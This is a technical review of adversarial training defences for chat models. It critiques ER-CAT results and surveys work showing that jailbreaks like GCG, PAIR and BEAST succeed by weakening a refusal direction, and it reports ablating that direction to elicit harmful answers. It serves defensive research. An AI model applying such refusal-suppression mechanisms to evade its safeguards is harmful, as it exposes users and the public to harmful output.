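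The success of one-step training fits the smoothness argument, since a single step reaches the worst point in the ball if the loss is linear there. It also follows from Fu and Wang's small model, where, at the end of training, shifting an example's embedding by $\delta_i$ changes the prediction by $p_i\,(q\cdot\delta_i)/N$. This change is linear in the shift, so the gradient for each example points along $q$ or directly away from it, whichever increases the existing error. One step of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction gives exactly the worst case.

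The same formula shows what random shifts would do. If each $\delta_i$ has length ε and a random direction in d dimensions, the average squared change in the prediction is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2\,\lVert q\rVert_2^2}{N^2 d}\sum_{i=1}^N p_i^2$$

This is still a ridge penalty, but it is Nd times smaller than the worst-case bound on the same quantity, because random shifts rarely point along q and partly cancel across examples. With 40 examples and 10 dimensions, random shifts would have to be 20 times as long to match that bound.

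The smoothness theory predicts that models will refuse more harmless requests, because flatness makes similar prompts harder to separate. Accuracy also falls in Fu and Wang's model, but that model has no separate category for harmless prompts. The BERT classifiers fit neither prediction well, because their accuracy on unaltered text did not fall.

The difference between suffixes and rewordings is the hardest result to explain. A rewording can change every embedding in the request, but so can the 64 examples of compliance that CAT defeated, because they move the request to new positions. Fu and Wang's proof doesn't cover rewordings because it assumes that the query stays the same. CAT could protect against suffixes but not rewordings if suffixes disturb the same internal features as shifted vectors, while rewordings produce harmful answers in another way. Testing this explanation requires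 measurements inside the trained models.

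## Testing the prediction about the embedding matrix

Fu and Wang tested their theory on language models by adding to CAT a penalty on uneven singular values. The new method, ER-CAT, made some models more robust and others more useful, but it did not improve both in any of the six models they trained. They changed another setting at the same time, so the experiment cannot isolate the penalty's effect.

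### The penalty

The bound in Theorem 2 is lower when the embedding matrix has no very large or very small singular values. ER-CAT (short for embedding-regularized continuous adversarial training) therefore minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CAT}}(\theta,\alpha)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W^E$, $\bar\sigma$ is their mean, α is the weight on the adversarial part of the CAT loss, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fu and Wang call the penalty a variance, but it is a sum instead of an average. For embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, it is 4,096 times the variance. The toy embedding matrix has singular values √2 and 1, each 0.207 from their mean, so its penalty is 0.086β.

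The gradient of the penalty with respect to $W^E$ is

$$2\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)\,u_i v_i^\top$$

where $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the i-th principal directions before and after multiplication by $W^E$. A small step of ordinary gradient descent on the penalty reduces the singular values above the mean and raises those below it. The differences $\sigma_i-\bar\sigma$ add up to zero, so the mean stays the same.

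Computing the singular values at every step made training 87 to 203 seconds longer, an increase of 9% to 36% depending on the model.

### Six models and six attacks

Fu and Wang trained six chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, once with CAT and once with ER-CAT. They attacked each model with 100 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, another public collection. Four of the six attacks append a 20-token suffix, and the other two, DeepInception and PAIR, rewrite the prompt. They sent each finished attack prompt to the model five times. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that drew an answer an automatic judge rated harmful.

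They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. A second language model compared each answer with one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, is 50% when the tested model's answers are as good as Davinci003's.

The table shows each result for CAT and then ER-CAT. The averages follow from the published rates for the individual attacks.

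| Model | GCG success | Average success of six attacks | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% → 16.4% | 7.6% → 10.9% | 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% → 7.6% | 4.9% → 5.8% | 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% → 15.6% | 12.4% → 5.7% | 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% → 16.8% | 12.5% → 9.0% | 77.1% → 74.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% → 2.4% | 2.1% → 2.5% | 45.7% → 29.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% → 16.0% | 6.1% → 6.3% | 41.8% → 40.4% |

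Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances robustness and usefulness better. On Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, the win rate nearly doubled while most attacks became only slightly more successful. The exception was PAIR, whose success rate on Vicuna-7B rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded less often and the win rate fell by no more than about three points.

Their discussion of this balance leaves out the last two models, which do not fit the conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell by 16 points with little change in robustness, and the BEAST attack's success rate against it rose from 4.4% to 9.0%. Gemma-2B did slightly worse on both averages.

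The strongest evidence for ER-CAT comes from Llama-2-7B, where all six attacks became less successful. But CAT had worked poorly on that model. It reduced BEAST's success rate only from 18.2% to 17.2%, and GCQ, another suffix attack, succeeded more often after CAT (8.0%) than before (5.6%). Some of ER-CAT's advantage may therefore come from an unusually weak CAT run.

The smaller differences could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference in GCG success on Vicuna-7B would be about 2.2 percentage points if the five attempts with each prompt were independent, and about 5 if all five always gave the same result. The observed difference is 3.8 points. These standard errors account only for the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. Training the same model twice can also give different results, and Fu and Wang report only one result for each combination of model and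 method.

### Two changes at once

The weight α was 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. ER-CAT thus puts a fifth as much weight on refusing perturbed harmful prompts, relative to answering ordinary questions well. A lower α should by itself make a model more useful and less robust, as happened on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. For Vicuna-7B, the main comparison covers only two of the four possible combinations:

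| | No penalty (β = 0) | Penalty (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | CAT: GCG 12.6%, win rate 36.7% | Not reported |
| α = 0.1 | Not reported | ER-CAT: GCG 16.4%, win rate 65.1% |

Either change could explain the difference between the two filled cells, and so could the combination.

The lower weight does not easily explain the results for every model. Llama-2-7B became more robust even though refusal had less weight in training, and Llama-3.1-8B became less useful even though ordinary answers had more. The penalty could explain these results, but so could variation between training runs.

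Other settings also have large effects. When Fu and Wang replaced CAT's original loss thresholds with looser ones, the win rate rose from 71.1% to 77.1% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 52.5% to 45.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Xhonneux and colleagues expected that better settings alone would considerably improve CAT's balance between robustness and usefulness. A new method therefore needs to be compared with a version of CAT that has been tuned as carefully.

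Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison when they added WARDEN's reweighting to CAT. They kept the attack, the optimiser, the training budget and the weight on ordinary answers the same, and tuned only the reweighting's own settings. They cite the work on ER-CAT but do not test ER-CAT itself.

### Changing the strength of the penalty

If the penalty caused the improvements, changing β should change the results. Fu and Wang tried six values on two models:

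| β | Vicuna-7B: GCG | Vicuna-7B: win rate | Qwen2.5-7B: GCG | Qwen2.5-7B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.8% | 59.0% | 16.8% | 74.6% |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 57.2% | 17.8% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% | 65.1% | 16.8% | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 30.0% | 70.3% | 14.2% | 65.9% |
| 0.8 | 17.0% | 68.3% | 14.6% | 68.7% |
| 1.0 | 16.2% | 59.7% | 18.8% | 72.2% |

Neither model shows a steady trend. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate jumps to 30.0% at β = 0.6 and returns to 17.0% at 0.8. The penalty does not obviously explain this jump, so it probably reflects variation between training runs. The jump is larger than any difference in GCG success between CAT and ER-CAT in the main results.

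Some of these results do favour ER-CAT. At β = 0.4, Vicuna-7B was slightly more robust to GCG and BEAST than after CAT, and its win rate was 20 points higher. The win rate was at least 57% for every β, compared with 36.7% for CAT. But if all these models used the α of 0.1 that Fu and Wang give for ER-CAT, the lower weight could explain why the win rate was higher for every β. A model trained with α = 0.1 and β = 0 would test this, but the smallest β in the table is 0.2.

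Fu and Wang suggest that β matters little because of their optimiser, AdamW. AdamW divides the average recent gradient of each weight by an estimate of that gradient's typical size, so multiplying the whole loss by ten barely changes the training. But β multiplies only the penalty, so changing it can reverse the direction in which a weight moves. Suppose the gradient of the CAT loss for some weight is 1 and the gradient of the penalty, before multiplication by β, is −20. The total is −3 at β = 0.2 and −19 at β = 1. Both are negative, so AdamW's first step moves the weight by the same amount in the same direction. If the penalty's gradient were −2, the totals would be 0.6 and −1, and the first step would move the weight in opposite directions.

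This explanation therefore requires the penalty to dominate the updates to the embedding matrix at every β tested. Training would then adjust the embeddings mainly to even out their singular values, and hardly at all to resist attacks. Most of the resistance would have to come from changes to the attention weights, which the penalty does not act on directly. β would also have little effect if the penalty were too weak to matter at any of these values, in which case ER-CAT would be little more than CAT with a smaller α. Recording the sizes of the two gradients during training would distinguish these cases.

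### Did the singular values change?

Fu and Wang tracked the singular values throughout training. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT lowered the largest, raised the smallest and reduced their standard deviation. The penalty thus moved the singular values in the intended direction, but Fu and Wang acknowledge that the reduction in spread "might not be large enough".

LoRA limited the reduction because the matrix it added to the embedding layer had rank 1,024. After adding a matrix of that rank, the i-th largest singular value must lie between the original values ranked 1,024 places below and above it. The layer has 4,096 singular values, so the largest and smallest must stay at least as far apart as the original values at ranks 1,025 and 3,072. The short training run probably limited the reduction further.

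A small change in the spread makes it harder to attribute a 28-point rise in Vicuna-7B's win rate to the penalty. Fu and Wang do not report whether the models whose singular values became more even also gained more robustness. Checking this would test the theory more directly than comparing the two methods.

Even in the small model, making the singular values closer to equal does not always weaken an attack. When the input coordinates are independent with variance 1, an attack on the raw inputs has an average squared effect exactly proportional to $\sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the share of the correct answer that the model recovers along the i-th direction.

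For the toy matrix with 40 examples and ε = 0.5, replacing both singular values with their mean lowers the fraction in Theorem 2's bound from 4.7 to 1.9. But the exact sum rises from 0.752 to 0.767, so the attack becomes 2% stronger. (The paper does not include this calculation.) The bound falls only because its proof replaces every denominator with the smallest one.

More generally, the effect of evening out the singular values around a fixed mean depends on the two terms in the denominator of $a_i$, $\gamma\sigma_i^2$ and $d_0\epsilon^2$. Evening them out strengthens the attack if $\gamma\sigma_i^2$ is greater than $d_0\epsilon^2$ in every direction, and weakens it if $\gamma\sigma_i^2$ is smaller in every direction. A controlled test that found no benefit from the penalty would be evidence against using the bound to design embedding matrices, but it would not contradict the more basic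 result that perturbing embeddings in training shrinks the attention weights.

### Changing the radius

The theorem's main prediction is about the perturbation radius ε rather than the penalty, so the main comparison, which fixes ε at 0.05, cannot test it. Fu and Wang varied the radius in a smaller experiment that they call preliminary. They trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with seven radii from 0 to 0.1 and measured the win rate and the success of the GCG and BEAST attacks.

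On Vicuna-7B, CAT and ER-CAT remained similarly robust as the radius grew, but CAT's win rate fell rapidly. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAT was very sensitive to the radius and ER-CAT less so. Above a radius of 0.02, ER-CAT was more robust in most cases. Fu and Wang use these results to compare the two methods and do not claim that a larger radius consistently made either one more robust. The reported results of the earlier Gemma experiment conflict, so they do not settle the question either.

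The difference in α may also affect this comparison. The radius affects only the adversarial part of the loss, so changing it should affect a model less when that part has a fifth of the weight, even without a penalty on singular values.

### A comparison that would settle it

A better experiment would train models with both values of α, with and without the penalty, and at several radii including zero. Each combination would be repeated with different random seeds to show how much results vary by chance. With four radii and five seeds, this would require 80 runs, or about 23 hours of training on Vicuna-7B, where one run took Fu and Wang about 17 minutes. Running the attacks on all 80 models would take more time, but a first test needs only the missing version of CAT with α = 0.1.

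Researchers should also apply the penalty in a separate step from the rest of the loss, so that AdamW's rescaling does not hide the effect of β. AdamW already handles weight decay this way, shrinking the weights in a step that skips the rescaling. Researchers could then choose values of β that produce small, medium and large changes in the spread, and measure the singular values before and after training.

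If α explains the result on Vicuna-7B, CAT with α = 0.1 and no penalty should also reach a win rate of about 65%, with GCG succeeding about 16% of the time. If the advice about the embedding matrix is right, the penalty should make attacks less successful at the same α and radius, and models whose singular values become more even should improve more. A larger radius should also reduce attack success when α and β stay the same. Measuring the win rate and how often each model refuses harmless requests would show whether any improvement comes only from refusing more often.

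## What perturbation training changes inside a model

Training on shifted vectors may protect against altered text because both kinds of input weaken the same internal signal that leads the model to refuse. If so, the protection would carry over even if the two kinds of input were far apart. Many jailbreaks do weaken such a signal, and restoring it largely stops them. But a model that keeps the signal under one attack can still be vulnerable to another.

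### Directions in activation space

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. Some properties of a text correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors, and activations further along that direction indicate more of the property. To find such a direction, researchers can average the activations of texts that have the property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. Suppose activations have two coordinates and average (3, 1) for positive film reviews and (1, 1) for negative ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the first coordinate measures how positive a new review is. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activations.

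*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one such direction. Let s be the strength of this refusal signal for a given prompt. If a harmful answer becomes likely mainly when s is low, then CAT's search for a harmful answer will tend to find shifts that lower s. Training on those shifts can make the model robust in two ways:

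- The model may learn to refuse even when s is low. This would stop every text attack that works only by lowering s, wherever its embeddings lie.
- The model may learn to keep s high when its embeddings shift slightly. This promises less, because altered text could still lower s in a way that small shifts do not.

### Do different attacks weaken the same signal?

In Qwen 1.8B Chat, one adversarial suffix lowered the refusal signal of 128 harmful requests to about the level of harmless ones, while random suffixes left it high. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) measured how successful GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks changed the activations of the original request in three models. On average, all four attacks moved the activations away from refusal far more than chance would predict, except in the earliest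 layers. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that six attacks lowered the refusal signal, by up to 83%.

These are correlations, and the weaker signal could be a side effect of a successful attack. Yu and colleagues therefore held the signal at its usual level for harmful requests while the models answered the attack prompts. This disabled most attacks and barely changed two measures of general ability. Coalson and Hong added a control in one Gemma2-9B model, where FlipAttack had lowered the signal by 96% and succeeded on 82% of requests. Restoring the signal reduced the success rate to zero, but adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

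Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, ran a similar test on OLMo-2-7B. Their attack leaves the text unchanged and alters only how it is split into tokens. When they strengthened the refusal signal on 80 successful attack prompts, the share of harmful answers fell to 5%, compared with 92.5% for a random direction. The same change also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts, and such a strong push toward refusal could stop an attack that had worked in some other way. The test shows that the refusal signal can cause refusal, but it is weaker evidence that the attack succeeded by lowering that signal.

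Comparisons of successful and failed attacks give mixed results. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that refusal features weakened when a reworded request succeeded and changed little when the model still refused. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured a related signal for harmfulness and found no clear relationship between how much a type of jailbreak lowered the signal and how often that type succeeded.

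### Training a model to refuse without the signal

Yu and colleagues turned their findings into a training method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). It suppresses the refusal signal on about half of the harmful training examples and trains the model to refuse anyway. The training data also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, to keep the model useful. The signal's direction shifts as the weights change, so the algorithm measures it again every four training steps.

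The table gives attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automatic judges. The refusal training in the third column uses the same examples as ReFAT but does not alter the signal.

| Model and attack | Original | Refusal training | CAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
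| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 45.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-7B, GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 14.9% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-7B, PAIR | 38.4% | 29.5% | 14.8% | 8.8% |

ReFAT and CAT performed similarly against GCG. On all three models, ReFAT did better against PAIR and also answered more of the harmless XSTest requests, so its advantage did not come from refusing more. ReFAT may do better against PAIR because PAIR's rewordings lower the signal further than CAT's small shifts do, so training with the signal completely suppressed is better preparation.

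ReFAT also needs less compute because it does not search for a perturbation. Each training example takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT. Yu and colleagues say that CAT takes 10 times as much compute as ReFAT, and R2D2 1,700 times as much. Counting forward and backward passes together gives factors of about 9 and 1,000.

They justify skipping the search by arguing that suppressing the signal approximates the worst possible perturbation. To test this, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and directions from the last few layers ranked close to the worst. This test is easy to pass, because in 4,096 dimensions the most aligned of 99 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the gradient. If the loss is roughly linear, any direction with a slightly higher cosine would do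 more damage than all 99, but it could still be far weaker than the perturbation CAT would find.

Some GCG prompts still worked on the Llama model trained with ReFAT, especially when they led it to answer in another language or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues had measured the refusal direction on ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. Coalson and Hong found no official code for ReFAT and could not reliably reproduce its results.

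### Does CAT have the same effect?

If CAT teaches a model to refuse without the signal, suppressing the signal should cause fewer harmful answers after CAT than before it. Both teams found this. When Yu and colleagues suppressed the signal in Llama-3-8B, the original model gave harmful answers to 53.3% of requests, compared with 36.5% after CAT and 10.4% after ReFAT. Coalson and Hong found that CAT had a much larger effect across four models, reducing the average rate from about 75% to 5.5%.

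CAT even did better on Coalson and Hong's test than DeepRefusal, a successor to ReFAT that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. DeepRefusal suppresses the refusal signal at randomly chosen layers and token positions during training, but its average on the test was about 12%. CAT's better result is the best evidence that shifting embeddings can prepare a model for the loss of that signal.

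Excessive refusal explains some of CAT's result. After CAT, Llama3-8B answered 18% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 98%. But Gemma2-2B still answered 64% of them after CAT, and it gave harmful answers to at most 1% of harmful requests when the signal was suppressed.

Rewording still works after CAT, probably partly because it affects more than this one signal. On the same Gemma2-2B model, PAIR succeeded on 15.5% of requests, far more than suppressing the signal did. On Llama2-7B, PAIR succeeded on 31% and suppression on at most 3.5%. If PAIR worked only by lowering the signal, we would not expect it to do better than removing the signal altogether. Some of the difference arises because PAIR can try several wordings of each request.

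*JailbreakLens* (2024) suggests what that might be. Its probes classified prompts from DeepInception and two other rewriting methods as safe in every layer of the model. They classified prompts from other attacks less consistently in roughly the last ten layers. If a model represents a harmful request as harmless in every layer, protecting the step from recognising harm to refusing cannot make it refuse.

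### Latent perturbations concentrate the signal

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* compares three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with perturbations at the fourth layer. Both kinds of training differed slightly from CAT because they used perturbations from an earlier method that does not target a particular harmful answer.

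The experiment paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair. Singular value decomposition then split the differences into directions, or components, and measured how much of the variance each explained.

| Version | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Latent perturbations | about 54% | about 20% |

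Training with embedding perturbations barely changed the structure of the refusal signal, while training with latent perturbations concentrated about three quarters of its variance in two components. The researchers had expected latent training to spread the signal out.

They next measured how often each version still refused 520 harmful requests when they suppressed a refusal direction taken from one of the models:

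| Version | Its own direction | Original model's direction | Latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent perturbations | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The paper concludes that latent training makes a model better at resisting directions taken from other models but worse at resisting its own. The second finding is uncertain because the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% could be due to chance.

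The embedding-trained model seems the most robust to attacks using its own direction, but directions from both other models reduced its refusals further. Its own direction therefore poorly captured what its refusals depended on. When an attack using a model's own direction fails, it may only show that the direction was measured poorly. The fairest comparison uses the direction that worked best against all three models, which came from the latent-trained model. Under that attack, the latent-trained model refused the most requests and the original model the fewest, though all three refused less than a fifth.

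### Keeping the signal when the tokens change

Wolf and colleagues tried to keep the signal strong instead of training the model to work without it. They split the same prompt into tokens in many unusual ways, as Steger and colleagues had done for multiple-choice tasks. A frozen copy of the original model processes the prompt with its normal tokens, and the copy in training processes it with unusual ones. This consistency training penalises differences between the two copies' output probabilities or activations.

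The table shows results for OLMo-2-7B. The third column is the share of 63 attacked harmful prompts that a refusal probe still classified as harmful. Wolf and colleagues trained this probe on the original model and did not adjust it afterward.

| Training | Success of tokenisation attack | Prompts the probe still recognised | Success of BEAST suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 31.7% | 65.5% |
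| Match outputs, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 33.3% | Not reported |
| Match outputs, harmless and harmful prompts | 2.0% | 92.1% | 81.6% |
| Match activations in all layers at the end of the prompt | 3.8% | 98.4% | 45.5% |

Before training, the probe recognised every harmful prompt with normal tokens. Random splits of the same depth as the attack's reduced this to 60.3%, and the attack's choice of splits reduced it further. A second probe, which identified the prompt's topic, lost no more accuracy under the attack than under random splits. The attack's choice of splits therefore weakened the refusal signal without further weakening the model's recognition of the topic.

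Matching outputs on both kinds of prompt kept the refusal signal intact and cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 2%. But the suffix attack BEAST became more successful, even though the signal was now protected against unusual tokens. Wolf and colleagues did not measure the signal under BEAST, so the suffixes may still have lowered it in another way.

The only method that reduced BEAST's success on all three models in the study was matching activations in all layers at the end of the prompt. Also matching activations in all layers along the answer made OLMo-2-7B and gemma-3-4b more vulnerable to suffixes, so the number of layers does not fully explain the result. Wolf and colleagues did not test suffixes on models trained to match fewer layers.

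The method that transferred also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score by 29 percentage points and gemma-3-4b's score on a mathematics test by 54. Under BEAST, 41% of gemma's responses were degenerate text, such as one repeated token, which Wolf and colleagues did not count as harmful. BEAST's success rate on gemma appeared to fall from 46.5% to 24.5% because of this rule. Without it, the rate would have risen to 64%.

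### Where the theories agree and differ

The shared-signal account is compatible with Dai and colleagues' bound, under which robustness carries over to a new attack if the features that determine the output stay stable. The account also suggests which feature matters most for refusal. It resembles Fu and Wang's small model, where an attacker can change an example's score only by moving its embedding along one direction, and training makes the model less sensitive to that direction.

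This explanation differs from the smoothness argument on what needs to stay stable. After consistency training on harmless prompts alone, unusual tokens moved the final-layer activations of harmful prompts about three quarters less than before. The attack's success rate fell only from 40% to 31.5%, and the remaining movement still weakened the refusal signal. If general stability were enough, the success rate should have fallen much further.

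The wording of the training refusals also matters in this account, though Fu and Wang's model does not include it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked a fragile refusal signal in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to refusals that all begin the same way. Varied openings spread the signal over more dimensions and made it harder to suppress. CAT trains on a single refusal sentence, so varying that sentence might make CAT more effective.

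The theories also differ on which layer to perturb. Fu and Wang's model has only one attention layer, so their proof cannot compare layers. If robustness depends on the refusal signal, perturbations should work best in layers where the signal is already present. Yu and colleagues found that training was often most stable when they suppressed the signal in the last half or three quarters of the layers. In Coalson and Hong's tests, latent adversarial training also had a lower average attack success rate than CAT. But when Coalson and Hong suppressed the refusal signal, the latent-trained models gave harmful answers to about 22% of requests, four times the rate for CAT-trained models. Perturbing later layers may therefore help for a reason other than preparing the model to lose this signal.

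These measurements can't guarantee robustness, because they cover only the prompts and attacks that researchers tried, and a single direction may miss part of the mechanism. Coalson and Hong trained Llama3-8B to refuse through one new direction after another, then suppressed all ten they had found. Even then, the model gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests, so its refusals must have relied on something that none of the ten directions captured.

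A direct test of the account would measure how much CAT's perturbations lower the refusal signal in each layer, and compare this with the effects of suffixes and rewordings on the same requests. If the account is right, the perturbations and suffixes should lower the signal in similar layers, and CAT should reduce both effects. Rewordings that still work after CAT should either lower the signal further or leave it intact and act elsewhere in the model.
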